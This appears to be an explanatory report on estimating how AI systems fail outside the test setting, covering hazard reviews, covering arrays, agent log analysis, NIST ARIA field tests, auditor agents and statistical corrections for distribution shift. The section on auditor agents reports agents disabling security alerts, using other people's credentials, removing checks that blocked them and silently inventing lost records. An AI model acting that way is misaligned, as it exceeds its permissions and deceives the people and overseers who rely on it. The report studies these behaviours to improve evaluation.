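The easiest method is to write down what the system is for, who will use it, which cases they will use it on, and what will happen after it gives an answer. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports that a NIST draft recommends starting with a similar step, documenting what the evaluators want to measure and how they will use the results.

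For the invented scan reader, "marks suspicious chest scans of adults, for a radiologist to check the same day" is a better description than "detects lung disease", which is too vague. Someone at a clinic can object to the more specific description, perhaps because the clinic also scans teenagers or has no radiologist at weekends.

The evaluators can then hold a hazard review, in which they go through the work step by step with the people who do it. At each step they ask what could be missing, late, wrong, or more or less than usual. Chemical engineers use a well-known version, HAZOP (short for hazard and operability study). A review for the invented scan reader might produce this list:

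| Step | Question | Answer from the staff | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning the patient | What if the patient can't lie as usual? | Patients in pain often lie on one side | Position |
| Taking the scan | What if the dose is lower than usual? | Technicians reduce it for younger patients | Radiation dose |
| Sending the file | What if the file changes on the way? | The archive compresses large files | Compression |
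| Acting on the result | What if the result comes late? | Nobody reads results at night | Delay |

The delay does not affect how often the program misreads a scan, but it can make a mistake more harmful, so it also belongs in a risk assessment.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend involving the people a system will affect from the start, partly because they may know of uses and harms that its developers don't expect. This is plausible, but *Reality Check* is a position paper and does not measure how many problems such consultation catches. Evaluators also have to turn the uses and harms they learn about into tests. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* provides a checklist that covers whether a test's objective is concrete and measurable, and whether it reflects a realistic weakness.

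A hazard review depends on what its participants remember and can imagine. Technicians know how their clinic works without the program, but may not foresee that radiologists will start to skim the scans it marks as healthy. A group discussing Cowling's robot arm could easily have listed the room's brightness but forgotten the camera's automatic exposure. The review also doesn't show which of the listed variables matter.

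### Varying the listed conditions together

Suppose the review of the invented scan reader produces twelve variables with three values each. Testing all 531,441 combinations is impractical, but changing one variable at a time would miss interactions, such as the one between a low dose and a metal implant. A compromise is to use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different variables occurs at least once.

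A simpler case with three variables, each with two values, shows how this works. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Dose | Metal implant | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | Clear |
| 2 | Low | No | Blurred |
| 3 | Normal | Yes | Blurred |
| 4 | Normal | No | Clear |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of values. But no test combines a low dose, an implant and a blurred image, so the program will pass all four tests if it fails only on that combination.

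With twelve variables of three values, there are 66 ways to choose two variables and nine pairs of values for each, so the number of pairs is

$$\binom{12}{2} \times 3^2 = 66 \times 9 = 594$$

Each test includes 66 of these pairs, one for each combination of two variables. Any two variables have nine pairs of values, so at least nine tests are necessary, and 15 well-chosen tests are enough.

One scan per test would still be too few. If the program fails on 30% of low-dose scans of patients with implants, it will read a single such scan correctly 70% of the time, and the test will miss the problem. With 20 scans for each of the 15 combinations, or 300 in all, the chance that the program correctly reads all 20 scans in a given combination that includes both low dose and implants falls below 0.1%.

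When a combination produces many failures, the developers can change one variable at a time to find out which ones are responsible. If the failures mostly stop with a normal dose, and also with patients who have no implant, but continue when any other variable is changed, the abnormal dose and the implant together are probably the cause.

The array leaves at least 44% of the triples of values untested. There are 220 ways to choose three variables and 27 triples of values for each, or 5,940 triples. Each test includes 220 of them, so fifteen tests include at most 3,300. An array that covers all triples needs more than 27 tests and could still miss a failure that requires four conditions.

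Combinations of conditions are also harder to test with scans than with software. A software tester can set twelve options at will, but the developers of the hypothetical scan reader can't arrange for a patient with an implant to move during a low-dose scan. They have to search archives for such a scan or alter an existing image, and Taori and colleagues' results suggest that artificial changes are a poor substitute for natural ones. The share of failures in the array also doesn't estimate the failure rate in deployment, because the array gives rare and common conditions similar weight.

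A covering array varies only the variables that someone listed, but its results can hint at a missing one. If scans with the same values for all twelve listed variables almost always fail when they come from one clinic and almost never when they come from another, the clinics probably differ in a thirteenth variable.

### Reading what happened instead of only the score

An AI agent's log records its instructions, the actions it took, the responses it received and the grader's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* uses τ-Bench Airline to show the value of reading logs. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks with a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds.

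The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where more capable models did relatively badly, since this suggests a fault in the task. They then had language models read the logs and judge whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. They also checked each task themselves. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

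The researchers measured how often a model completed a task on all five attempts. Across 13 models, the average was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, which implies that models completed faulty tasks on all five attempts only about 1.6% of the time. The corrected average may be too high, because a search that starts with failed tasks is unlikely to find errors that let wrong answers pass.

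Reading the logs also revealed a variable that could matter in deployment, which is how hard customers argue. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to this pressure about four times as often. Both models are old now, but an airline choosing between two newer ones with equal scores could face the same problem. If real customers argue more often than simulated ones, or learn that arguing works, the model that gives in more often will do worse than the other.

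The paper lists other obstacles to external validity that logs have exposed. Pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, can stop an agent that is otherwise good at browsing. Small changes to the prompt or the supporting software can also change a result considerably. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, about half of the solutions that passed would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Sometimes the score is too low, because an agent does useful intermediate work but doesn't finish the task.

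The amount of checking an automated reading of the logs needs depends on its purpose. If evaluators are looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, the main danger is missing a real case. False alarms do little harm because a person can check each one. If evaluators want to know how often something happens, both false alarms and missed cases distort the answer. The paper therefore recommends comparing the automated judgements with human ones, on logs that weren't used to develop the instructions.

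Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that make tools for reading logs, so they have an interest in promoting the practice. However, the paper reports that another group had independently found many of the same faults in τ-Bench Airline.

Logs are also limited to what somebody decided to record. Without Cowling's video, for example, a log of the robot arm's movements and successes would have contained no sign of the cameras' automatic exposure.

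### Searching for groups of cases that fail together

A program that reads scans doesn't leave a long record of actions, so its developers have to look for patterns across cases. Suppose the scan reader fails on 100 of 2,000 test scans, or 5%. The files also record details that nobody has examined, such as the time of day and the scanner model. The developers compare failure rates across every group these details define and find 14 failures among the 80 scans taken at night, where they would have expected four at the overall rate.

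The standard deviation due to chance is about two failures, so this is a large excess. But if the developers compared 200 such groups, about ten would look unusual at the 5% significance level even if the true failure rate were the same in all of them. A group of 80 scans with eight failures could easily be a false alarm, so the developers should test the program on a new set of night scans before concluding anything.

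If the link with time of day holds, evaluators still have to explain it, since darkness outside doesn't affect a scan. They might learn from the staff that the clinic switches off its main scanner at night and uses an old portable one. In that case, the recorded time of day was correlated with a variable they hadn't modelled, which scanner was used.

The developers can also use software to group scans that look alike. They can then take the groups on which the model performs worst and ask a radiologist what the scans in each have in common. This can reveal a condition that the files don't label. But it is hard to tell whether poor results in a small group are due to chance, and no search can find a condition missing from the data. If all 2,000 scans come from new machines, the developers won't find a group of scans from old machines.

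### Watching ordinary users

In a field test, evaluators observe people using a system for ordinary purposes. The users bring their own questions and habits, so they can introduce variables that the evaluators never considered. NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme combines field tests with model testing and red teaming. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether a system has its claimed capabilities, and red teaming stress-tests it. NIST used fixed prompts for model testing, while human red teamers tried to make the system break its rules.

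Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. The subjects were deliberately harmless. NIST's report on the pilot (2025) describes plot spoilers as a stand-in for personal, proprietary or dangerous information.

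*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the public red-teaming exercise that accompanied the pilot in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues wanted outsiders because a developer's own testers may be too alike, or may look only for the kinds of harm on the developer's list. In a questionnaire, NIST also asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario, a simple way to learn about problems that nobody had listed.

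The field testers had looser instructions. They planned a meal around their own preferences, for example, and could talk with the application for as long as they liked.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications. The scores, which run from 0 to 10, combine the testers' questionnaire answers with annotators' assessments of 196 sessions. A higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work as intended.

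| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because their applications and tasks differ. The fixed prompts made the television guide look better than it did in ordinary use and the meal planner look much worse.

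Greenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations for the meal planner's result. Its users may have overlooked mistakes that annotators noticed, the application may have handled isolated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. In NIST's more detailed scores, annotators gave the field conversations 3.56, while users gave them 2.03. Users may well have overlooked some problems, but even the annotators' score is far below 6.30, so the other explanations probably matter more. For example, one of the fixed prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which is presumably an uncommon request.

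These results are only suggestive. Greenberg and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, and they warn that some of the meal planner's high scores come from small samples. They had 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that none of 19 testers encounters it is

$$0.9^{19} \approx 14\%$$

NIST intends ARIA's field tests to show whether a system helps or harms people, which people, and how often. This would require many more participants. Schwartz and colleagues envisage hundreds or even thousands, observed over several sessions because people use a system differently as they get used to it. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations.

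Even a large field test is still somewhat artificial. A tester who plans a meal for a study may not cook it, so they may not notice that the recipe takes three hours or contains something a guest can't eat. Some problems will appear only when people depend on the system, which is one reason to keep monitoring it after release.

### Using AI agents to look for failures

Fixed prompts and ordinary users may both miss a failure that requires an unusual combination of circumstances. Evaluators can search for such failures deliberately, and some now use AI agents to do so. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes this as one of three ways it measures whether its models behave as intended.

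The first is to use fixed tests for known problems, such as bypassing a restriction or hiding an obstacle from the user. Because the tasks stay the same, the company can compare one model with the next. The second is to observe models during training and in real work. This covers a wider range of situations and can reveal problems that are difficult to imagine beforehand. For example, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the company's security alerts.

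OpenAI acknowledges that observation also has gaps. The company's monitors can overlook misbehaviour, its researchers use models differently from other people, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't see what the model would have done next.

The third way is to use auditor agents, which change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model responds, and use the response to choose the next change. OpenAI gives its auditors a lot of computing power. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI verifies the finding and adds new tests. However, it hasn't said how many attempts the auditors needed or how many of their findings were wrong,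 so outsiders can't judge how well the method works.

A search of this kind can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. Suppose an auditor agent tries 5,000 altered scans on the invented scan reader, which misreads 40 of them. That 0.8% is not an estimate of the failure rate at a clinic, because the agent chose scans that seemed likely to cause trouble and learned from its earlier attempts. A better agent would have found more failures in the same scan reader.

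A search can find a condition *c* with a high failure rate *f(c)*, but it doesn't measure the condition's share of cases, *p(c)*, which is also needed to calculate the overall failure rate. Suppose the program fails on 60% of scans where the patient lies at an angle and wears a metal clip. This condition adds 0.06 percentage points to the overall failure rate if it occurs in one scan in 1,000, but only 0.0006 points if it occurs in one in 100,000. To find out how common such scans are, the developers have to count them in a random sample from clinics. Schwartz and colleagues divide the work in the same way, with red teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out how common they are in regular use.

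How often a condition occurs in ordinary use matters less if somebody wants the system to fail. An attacker can choose a rare condition every time, so the effort an auditor needs to find it may be a better guide to the risk.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the auditor may be bad at finding its faults. Developers can partly test the auditor's ability by planting a fault in a copy of the system and seeing whether the auditor finds it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

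### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Even when applied thoroughly, these methods will miss some conditions. Evaluators can estimate how often they will encounter missed conditions by using the Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed as codebreakers in the Second World War.

Suppose the developers of the invented scan reader review 10,000 randomly chosen scans from clinics and note what kind of condition each one shows, such as "patient on one side" or "metal clip, low dose". They find that 40 kinds appear exactly once. If *N* is the number of cases and *n*₁ the number of kinds seen once, then the probability that the next case shows a kind not yet seen is about

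$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

To see why, imagine removing one of the 10,000 scans at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once in the whole pile, which is true of 40 scans. So a scan has about a 0.4% chance of being of a kind not found among 9,999 others from the same source, and the chance for the next scan is practically the same.

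The estimate has a margin of error, which depends partly on *n*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. A common approximation for the standard error is

$$SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{n_1 + 2n_2}}{N}$$

If 15 kinds appear twice, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.24% to 0.56%.

The developers can use this estimate instead of assuming that 2% of cases are untested. Suppose they expand their test to include every kind of condition they saw, and the program fails on 1% of these cases, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If about 0.4% of future cases involve other conditions, the overall failure rate should be between about 1.0%, if the program handles all of those cases correctly, and 1.4%, if it fails on all of them. The rule doesn't show what the unseen conditions are or how much harm they would do. A 0.4% chance of a new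 condition may be acceptable for a program that sorts holiday photographs but not for one that controls a radiation dose.

The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the reviewed ones. If the 10,000 scans come from ten clinics, the result applies to future scans from those clinics but not to scans from an eleventh. A clinic with an unusual machine may supply hundreds of scans that share the same peculiarity, so that peculiarity won't be counted among the kinds seen once, even though no other clinic has it.

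The developers can apply the same reasoning to clinics instead of scans. If 30 kinds of condition each appear at only one of the ten clinics, removing a clinic would remove three kinds on average. The developers should therefore expect about three new kinds at an eleventh clinic, assuming it is similar in size to the others and the ten are a fair sample.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice the conditions. If they overlook 30 of the 40 kinds that appear once, and record those scans as ordinary, the estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.1%. A careless review therefore makes a system look better understood than it is. Reviewers have to agree beforehand on what counts as a kind. If they treat every small difference as a new kind, all 10,000 scans will be unique and the estimate will be 100%.

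Even trained reviewers may be unable to tell whether an application has broken its rules. In one set of ARIA pilot ratings, which NIST lists as uncalibrated, annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, but couldn't tell in another 111, or 15% of the total.

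## How can a laboratory estimate be corrected for different conditions?

Evaluators who know which conditions differ between their test and a particular deployment can often correct the failure rate without running the system again. If they recorded those conditions, the correction is simple arithmetic. If they didn't, they can still work out how wrong the estimate might be, but the answer depends heavily on their assumptions about the unrecorded conditions.

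### Reweighting the test cases

The invented scan reader failed on 1.9% of scans in its developers' test, where 10% of scans were blurred. At the clinic with older equipment, 40% are blurred, and the scan reader would fail on 4.6%. Reweighting calculates the clinic's failure rate from the test results by counting blurred scans more and clear scans less, so that the test mix matches the clinic's.

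If *p(c)* is the share of test cases under condition *c*, *q(c)* is its share in deployment and *f(c)* is the failure rate in that condition, then the failure rate in deployment is

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_c q(c)\, f(c) = \sum_c p(c)\,\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}\, f(c)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary test average, except that each case is weighted by *q(c)/p(c)*. A clear scan gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and a blurred scan gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The nine failures among the clear scans then count as six, and the ten among the blurred scans count as 40. The corrected estimate is 46 failures in 1,000 scans, or 4.6%.

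When many variables are recorded, most combinations of their values contain too few cases for evaluators to calculate weights directly, but they can estimate the weights with a statistical model. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* describes a simple way to do this. The researchers pooled the records from two hospital sites and fitted a model that estimated, from a patient's characteristics, the probability that a record came from the second site. They weighted each record from the first site by this probability divided by one minus the probability. They used the weights to train a program for the second site, but the same weights can correct a test result.

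The method gives the right answer for the invented scan reader. If the developers pool their 1,000 test scans with 1,000 from the clinic, 400 of the 500 blurred scans come from the clinic. A blurred scan therefore has a 0.8 probability of coming from the clinic, and its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Of the 1,500 clear scans, 600 come from the clinic, so the probability is 0.4 and the weight is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

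Reweighting has a cost, because the corrected estimate relies mostly on the 100 blurred scans. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.67^2 + 100 \times 4^2} \approx 500$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of case *i*. The 1,000 test scans are thus worth about 500 scans from the clinic. Even this is optimistic, because the rule treats every result as equally variable, whereas results vary more on blurred scans, where the program fails more often. Taking the two failure rates into account, the test is worth only about 300 scans from the clinic. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2% to 7.0%. A test on 1,000 scans from the clinic itself would have given about 3.3% to 5.9%.

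The developers can recover the lost precision by testing more examples of the scarce condition. If they add 900 blurred scans, as in an earlier example, reweighting the enlarged test to the clinic's mix still gives an estimate of 4.6%, but with a much narrower interval of about 3.8% to 5.4%.

Very large weights are a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. If only one of the 1,000 test scans shows a metal implant but 5% of the clinic's patients have one, that scan gets a weight of 50. Misreading that one scan would then add 5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

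### What reweighting takes for granted

For reweighting to work, every condition in deployment must appear in the test. If the clinic scans children and the test included only adults, the weight for children would be their share at the clinic divided by zero. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) explains that reweighting can handle a large shift but generally needs some overlap between the old cases and the new ones.

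The failure rate within each recorded condition also has to be the same in the test and in deployment. This is harder to check because it requires correct diagnoses from the clinic. In the earlier example of blur with two unrecorded causes, reweighting by sharpness would have given a failure rate of 4.6% instead of the true 8.6%.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that discovered such a problem late. The retailer used a program to predict which customers were about to leave. A few months later, when it could see who had actually left, it found that the predictions had become much worse for customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. A later analysis found that the mix of customers had changed and that a second type of shift had also occurred. Reweighting could have corrected the retailer's estimate for the first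 shift but not the second.

### An old machine that nobody recorded

Even if evaluators know nothing about how a system performs in some unrecorded condition, they can limit the damage to their estimate by limiting how common the condition is. Suppose that up to 5% of the clinic's scans come from an old machine that the test did not include, and that the estimate of 4.6% is right for all the others. If *u* is the machine's share of scans and *g* is the failure rate on them, then the overall failure rate is

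$$F = (1-u) \times 4.6\% + u \times g$$

If 5% of scans come from the machine, the failure rate is 4.4% if the program reads all of them correctly and 9.4% if it misreads all of them. The developers can report this range, which does not account for the sampling error in the 4.6%.

The gap between the two ends of the range equals the old machine's share of scans, so more scans from the other machines would not narrow it. Asking the clinic about that share might. If the clinic says that the old machine takes at most 1% of its scans, the range shrinks to between 4.6% and 5.6%. A small test on that machine would also help. If it showed that the program misreads at most 40% of the machine's scans, the upper end of the original range would fall from 9.4% to 6.4%.

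It is often more useful to reverse the calculation and ask how bad the unrecorded condition would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the clinic will buy the program only if it fails on no more than 8% of scans. If the program misreads 40% of scans from the old machine, the share at which the total reaches the limit is

$$u^{*} = \frac{8\% - 4.6\%}{40\% - 4.6\%} \approx 9.6\%$$

If the program misreads every scan from the machine, the total failure rate reaches the limit when those scans make up 3.6% of all scans. If it misreads 20% of them, their share has to reach 22%. If it misreads fewer than 8% of them, the total stays within the limit whatever their share.

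Break-even figures are easy to discuss because a technician who has never heard of reweighting can say whether the old machine takes a tenth of the clinic's scans. But sampling error in the original estimate also affects these figures. If the true failure rate on the other scans is 7.0%, the upper end of the confidence interval, the break-even share for the old machine falls from 9.6% to 3.0%.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe a more general version of this reverse question, in which the analyst looks for the smallest change in the population that would turn a positive effect negative. They warn that a very small change is usually enough if the analyst allows every kind of change, so they recommend examining one variable at a time. If only the share of blurred scans changes, that share has to reach 78% before the scan reader's failure rate passes 8%, which would be unusual for a clinic.

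### Shifts that nobody can name

Evaluators can calculate the bounds on the old machine only if they have thought of that machine. To allow for shifts they can't specify, they have to make a more general assumption about how deployment differs from the test.

**Worst-case bounds.** The evaluator limits how different the two populations may be and then looks for the most damaging difference within that limit. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical populations and grows as they diverge:

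$$D = \sum_c q(c) \log \frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

For a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann derive the 95% interval

$$\text{average} \pm \left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{2D}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of cases. If *D* is at most 0.02, the margin is 0.40 with 100 cases and 0.22 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.20, because the second term doesn't depend on *n*.

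Worst-case bounds can be extremely pessimistic. In the mix of clear and blurred scans, the invented clinic differs from the developers' test by *D* = 0.31. If the developers also allow for a hidden shift of the same size, the worst case is a failure rate of about 28%. A hidden shift of *D* = 0.011, less than a twentieth of the visible one, could raise the rate from 4.6% to 8%. Both figures assume that the whole hidden shift goes into making failures more common. The evaluator also has to choose the limit on the hidden shift. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest measuring how much existing datasets differ, for example between countries, to see which values are realistic.

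**Random shifts.** In *Calibrated inference* (2023), Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume instead that many small accidents of data collection have made some kinds of case slightly too common and others slightly too rare, without favouring any particular kind. The estimate is then right on average but varies more than the usual formula implies, so the 95% interval becomes

$$\text{estimate} \pm 1.96 \times \delta \times SE$$

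where *SE* is the usual standard error and *δ* is a factor that widens the interval. It equals 1 if there has been no shift.

In one version of the model, *δ*² is about 1 + *n/m*, where a smaller *m* means a more severe distortion. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*. No matter how many cases the evaluator tests, the estimate will be no more precise than one based on *m* cases from the right population.

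Jeong and Rothenhäusler estimate *δ* by calculating the same quantity in several ways that should give the same result. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the data is probably distorted and the interval should be wider. This only works if the methods differ enough, since ten nearly identical calculations will agree even if the data is badly distorted.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give a second way to estimate *δ*, using averages already known for the target population. Suppose the clinic publishes its patients' average age, their average weight and the share who are women. After reweighting for sharpness, the developers find that their test's averages differ from these figures by one, two and three standard errors. Without any shift, the squares of these differences would average about 1. Here they average (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or 4.7, and *δ* is the square root of that, about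 2.2. Because this estimate uses only three averages, the multiplier of 1.96 should also rise to about 3.2. The interval for the clinic's failure rate then runs from 0 to about 13%, instead of from 2.2% to 7.0%.

In Jeong and Rothenhäusler's simulations, the widened intervals contained the true value much more often than the usual ones, especially with large samples and strong distortions. When one of their eight methods was wrong, the intervals became too wide rather than too narrow. They also split data on 649 Portuguese students into random halves 500 times and, in each half, ranked seven factors by their apparent effect on final grades. With their method, the two halves put the same factor first 21% of the time, compared with 10% when the analyst picked one of the possible calculations at random. The rankings were more stable, but both halves came from the same two schools, so this doesn't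 show that the intervals would be right at a third school.

The assumption that a shift favours no particular kind of case is strong. Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that their intervals may be too narrow or too wide if a shift affects some parts of the population more than others. An old scanner could easily cause such an uneven shift, since it mainly adds the blurred images that the program reads badly.

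**Safety factors.** The simplest approach is to multiply the laboratory estimate by a safety factor. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to organisations that plan to use groups of AI agents and first test them in simulation. The organisation multiplies the agents' failure rate in the simulation by the factor to estimate their failure rate in deployment. The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a restricted setting and larger for a simulation of something complex.

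Reid and colleagues have good reasons to expect simulations to miss failures. Testers often examine one agent at a time, give it fewer tools than it will have later, feed it tidy inputs and stop after a short run. The method's weakness is that the size of the factor is a matter of judgement, but an organisation could base that judgement on experience. If earlier versions of the invented scan reader failed between 1.5 and 4 times as often at clinics as in the test, a factor of 4 would be a cautious choice for the next version. It would raise the estimated failure rate from the test's 1.9% to 7.6%.

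A safety factor is useless if the simulation produced no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. After 300 successful runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, so multiplying that upper limit would be better. A safety factor also always raises the estimate, although Hsu and Arnesen found agents that did worse in tests than in real use.

The table applies each approach to the invented clinic.

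| Approach | What the evaluator has to supply | Estimated failure rate | Who might prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on one unrecorded condition | Its largest plausible share (here 5%) | 4.4–9.4% | A clinic that can count its own machines |
| Worst-case bounds | The largest plausible shift (here *D* = 0.31) | 0–28% | A bank or army that expects attackers |
| Random shifts | Known averages, or several methods that should agree | 0–13% | A developer who sells to many ordinary clinics |
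| Safety factor | A multiplier (here 4) | 7.6% | A small team that has only a simulation |

The ranges differ so much because they rest on different assumptions, and choosing the narrowest would be a mistake. A worst-case bound is a reasonable way to prepare for an attacker, who looks for cases where a system fails. But the next clinic considering the scan reader isn't trying to make it fail, and a range that extends to 28% would do little to help the clinic decide whether to buy it.

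### Can the visible shift predict the hidden one?

All four approaches require the evaluator to guess something important, usually the size of the hidden shift. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) tested whether evaluators could estimate its size from the shift they can see. They used two projects in which many research groups had repeated the same psychology experiments with different participants. In the Pipeline project, laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 groups of people. In Many Labs 1, researchers at 36 sites repeated classic and recent experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when a question emphasises losses instead of gains. Together, the projects provided 680 studies of 25 hypotheses.

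Jin and colleagues took pairs of sites that had run the same experiment and tried to predict the second site's result using all the data from the first. The only data they used from the second site were participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then checked whether the second site's actual result fell within the 95% prediction interval. A developer who has tested a program at one clinic and knows only the mix of scans at the next faces a similar problem.

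Intervals that assumed no shift between sites contained the real result less than 95% of the time. The researchers tried adjusting for the participants' characteristics with two standard methods, one that chooses weights to make the two groups' averages match and one that combines weights with a model of the outcome. Both produced intervals that were still too narrow. In some cases they contained the real result even less often than the unadjusted intervals did, because they left out the uncertainty that remained after the adjustment. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the real results either.

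The recorded variables also explained little in other studies. Jin and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues on welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. They also cite Kern and colleagues, who found in another project that adjusted estimates were right on average across sites. The two findings are compatible because errors can be large at each site and still cancel out over many sites.

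Jin and colleagues divided the difference between two sites into a visible part and a hidden part. For failure rates, the division is

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\sum_c \big[q(c)-p(c)\big] f_{\text{old}}(c)}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{\sum_c q(c)\big[f_{\text{new}}(c)-f_{\text{old}}(c)\big]}_{\text{hidden}}$$

When the old machine caused most of the blur at the hypothetical clinic, the failure rate rose from 1.9% in the test to 8.6%. Reweighting can correct for the 2.7 points of the increase that came from the larger share of blurred scans, but not for the other 4.0 points, which came from the worse kind of blur.

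To compare the two sorts of shift, the researchers put both on a common scale. They measured the visible shift, *V*, by how far the average of each recorded variable had moved, in standard deviations. With *L* uncorrelated variables, where *d*ⱼ is the movement of variable *j*,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} d_j^{\,2}}$$

They divided the hidden part by the standard deviation of the outcomes that the recorded variables left unexplained. On this scale, the hidden shift was smaller than the visible one for most pairs of sites. It also tended to be larger where the visible shift was larger, for example when one site was in the United States and the other abroad. When they used other measures, the pattern disappeared or the resulting intervals were much wider.

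An evaluator who trusts this pattern can build a prediction interval from the visible shift alone:

$$\text{reweighted estimate} \pm V \times s$$

where *s* is the unexplained standard deviation. Suppose the developers of the invented scan reader recorded four variables, namely sharpness and the patient's age, sex and weight. The share of blurred scans rose from 10% to 40%, which is one standard deviation, and the other three averages stayed the same. *V* is therefore √(1/4), or 0.5. With an unexplained standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, the interval is 4.6% ± 6.7%, or 0 to 11.3%. It contains the clinic's true failure rate of 8.6%, which the ordinary confidence interval of 2.2% to 7.0% missed.

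In the psychology experiments, intervals of this kind contained the real result at least 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals did too, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had set their size using the actual differences between sites, which an evaluator normally wouldn't know. They also estimated the usual ratio of hidden to visible shift from other experiments at the same sites, and this brought the intervals close to the width that the true ratio would have given.

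Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with the same idea of random shifts. If many small random changes affect a population without favouring any characteristic, they should affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. The shift in the recorded characteristics is then a sample of the whole shift.

The pattern also held in a third dataset, whose researchers had deliberately chosen 13 very different groups of participants. The hidden shifts there were much smaller than the visible ones, so the intervals were wider than necessary. One would expect this if researchers look for variety in observable characteristics, such as age, and so increase the visible shift more than the hidden one.

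### What an AI test would need

These experiments measured how people respond to questions and stories, so they don't show that the failures of AI systems follow the same pattern. Part of the theory may not apply to those failures either. In most of the experiments, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two treatments, with the same probabilities at every site. Keeping those probabilities constant helps keep the hidden shift smaller than the visible one. A simple count of a program's failures involves no such assignment, so under the same model, with many recorded variables, the hidden shift would typically be as large as the visible one. The interval would then contain the new result only about two thirds of the time, and the evaluator would have to make it about twice as wide to get back to 95%.

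AI evaluators would also have to decide which variables to record before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could make a program look more predictable by recording variables that hardly vary, such as the day of the week. If the developers of the invented scan reader record only sharpness, *V* is 1.0 and the interval extends to 18%. If they also record 24 variables that are the same at the clinic as in the test, *V* falls to 0.2 and the interval is 1.9% to 7.3%, which no longer contains the true rate of 8.6%.

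The method fails if evaluators have matched the test to deployment on the recorded variables. Jin and colleagues point out that the visible shift is then zero, however much the hidden variables have shifted. This is a serious limitation for AI, because matching test questions to the topics users ask about is otherwise good practice. Evaluators who do this would have to measure the visible shift on other variables, such as the length or language of the questions. The method is also unsuitable when a shift has one large cause, such as a software update or an attacker, rather than many small ones.

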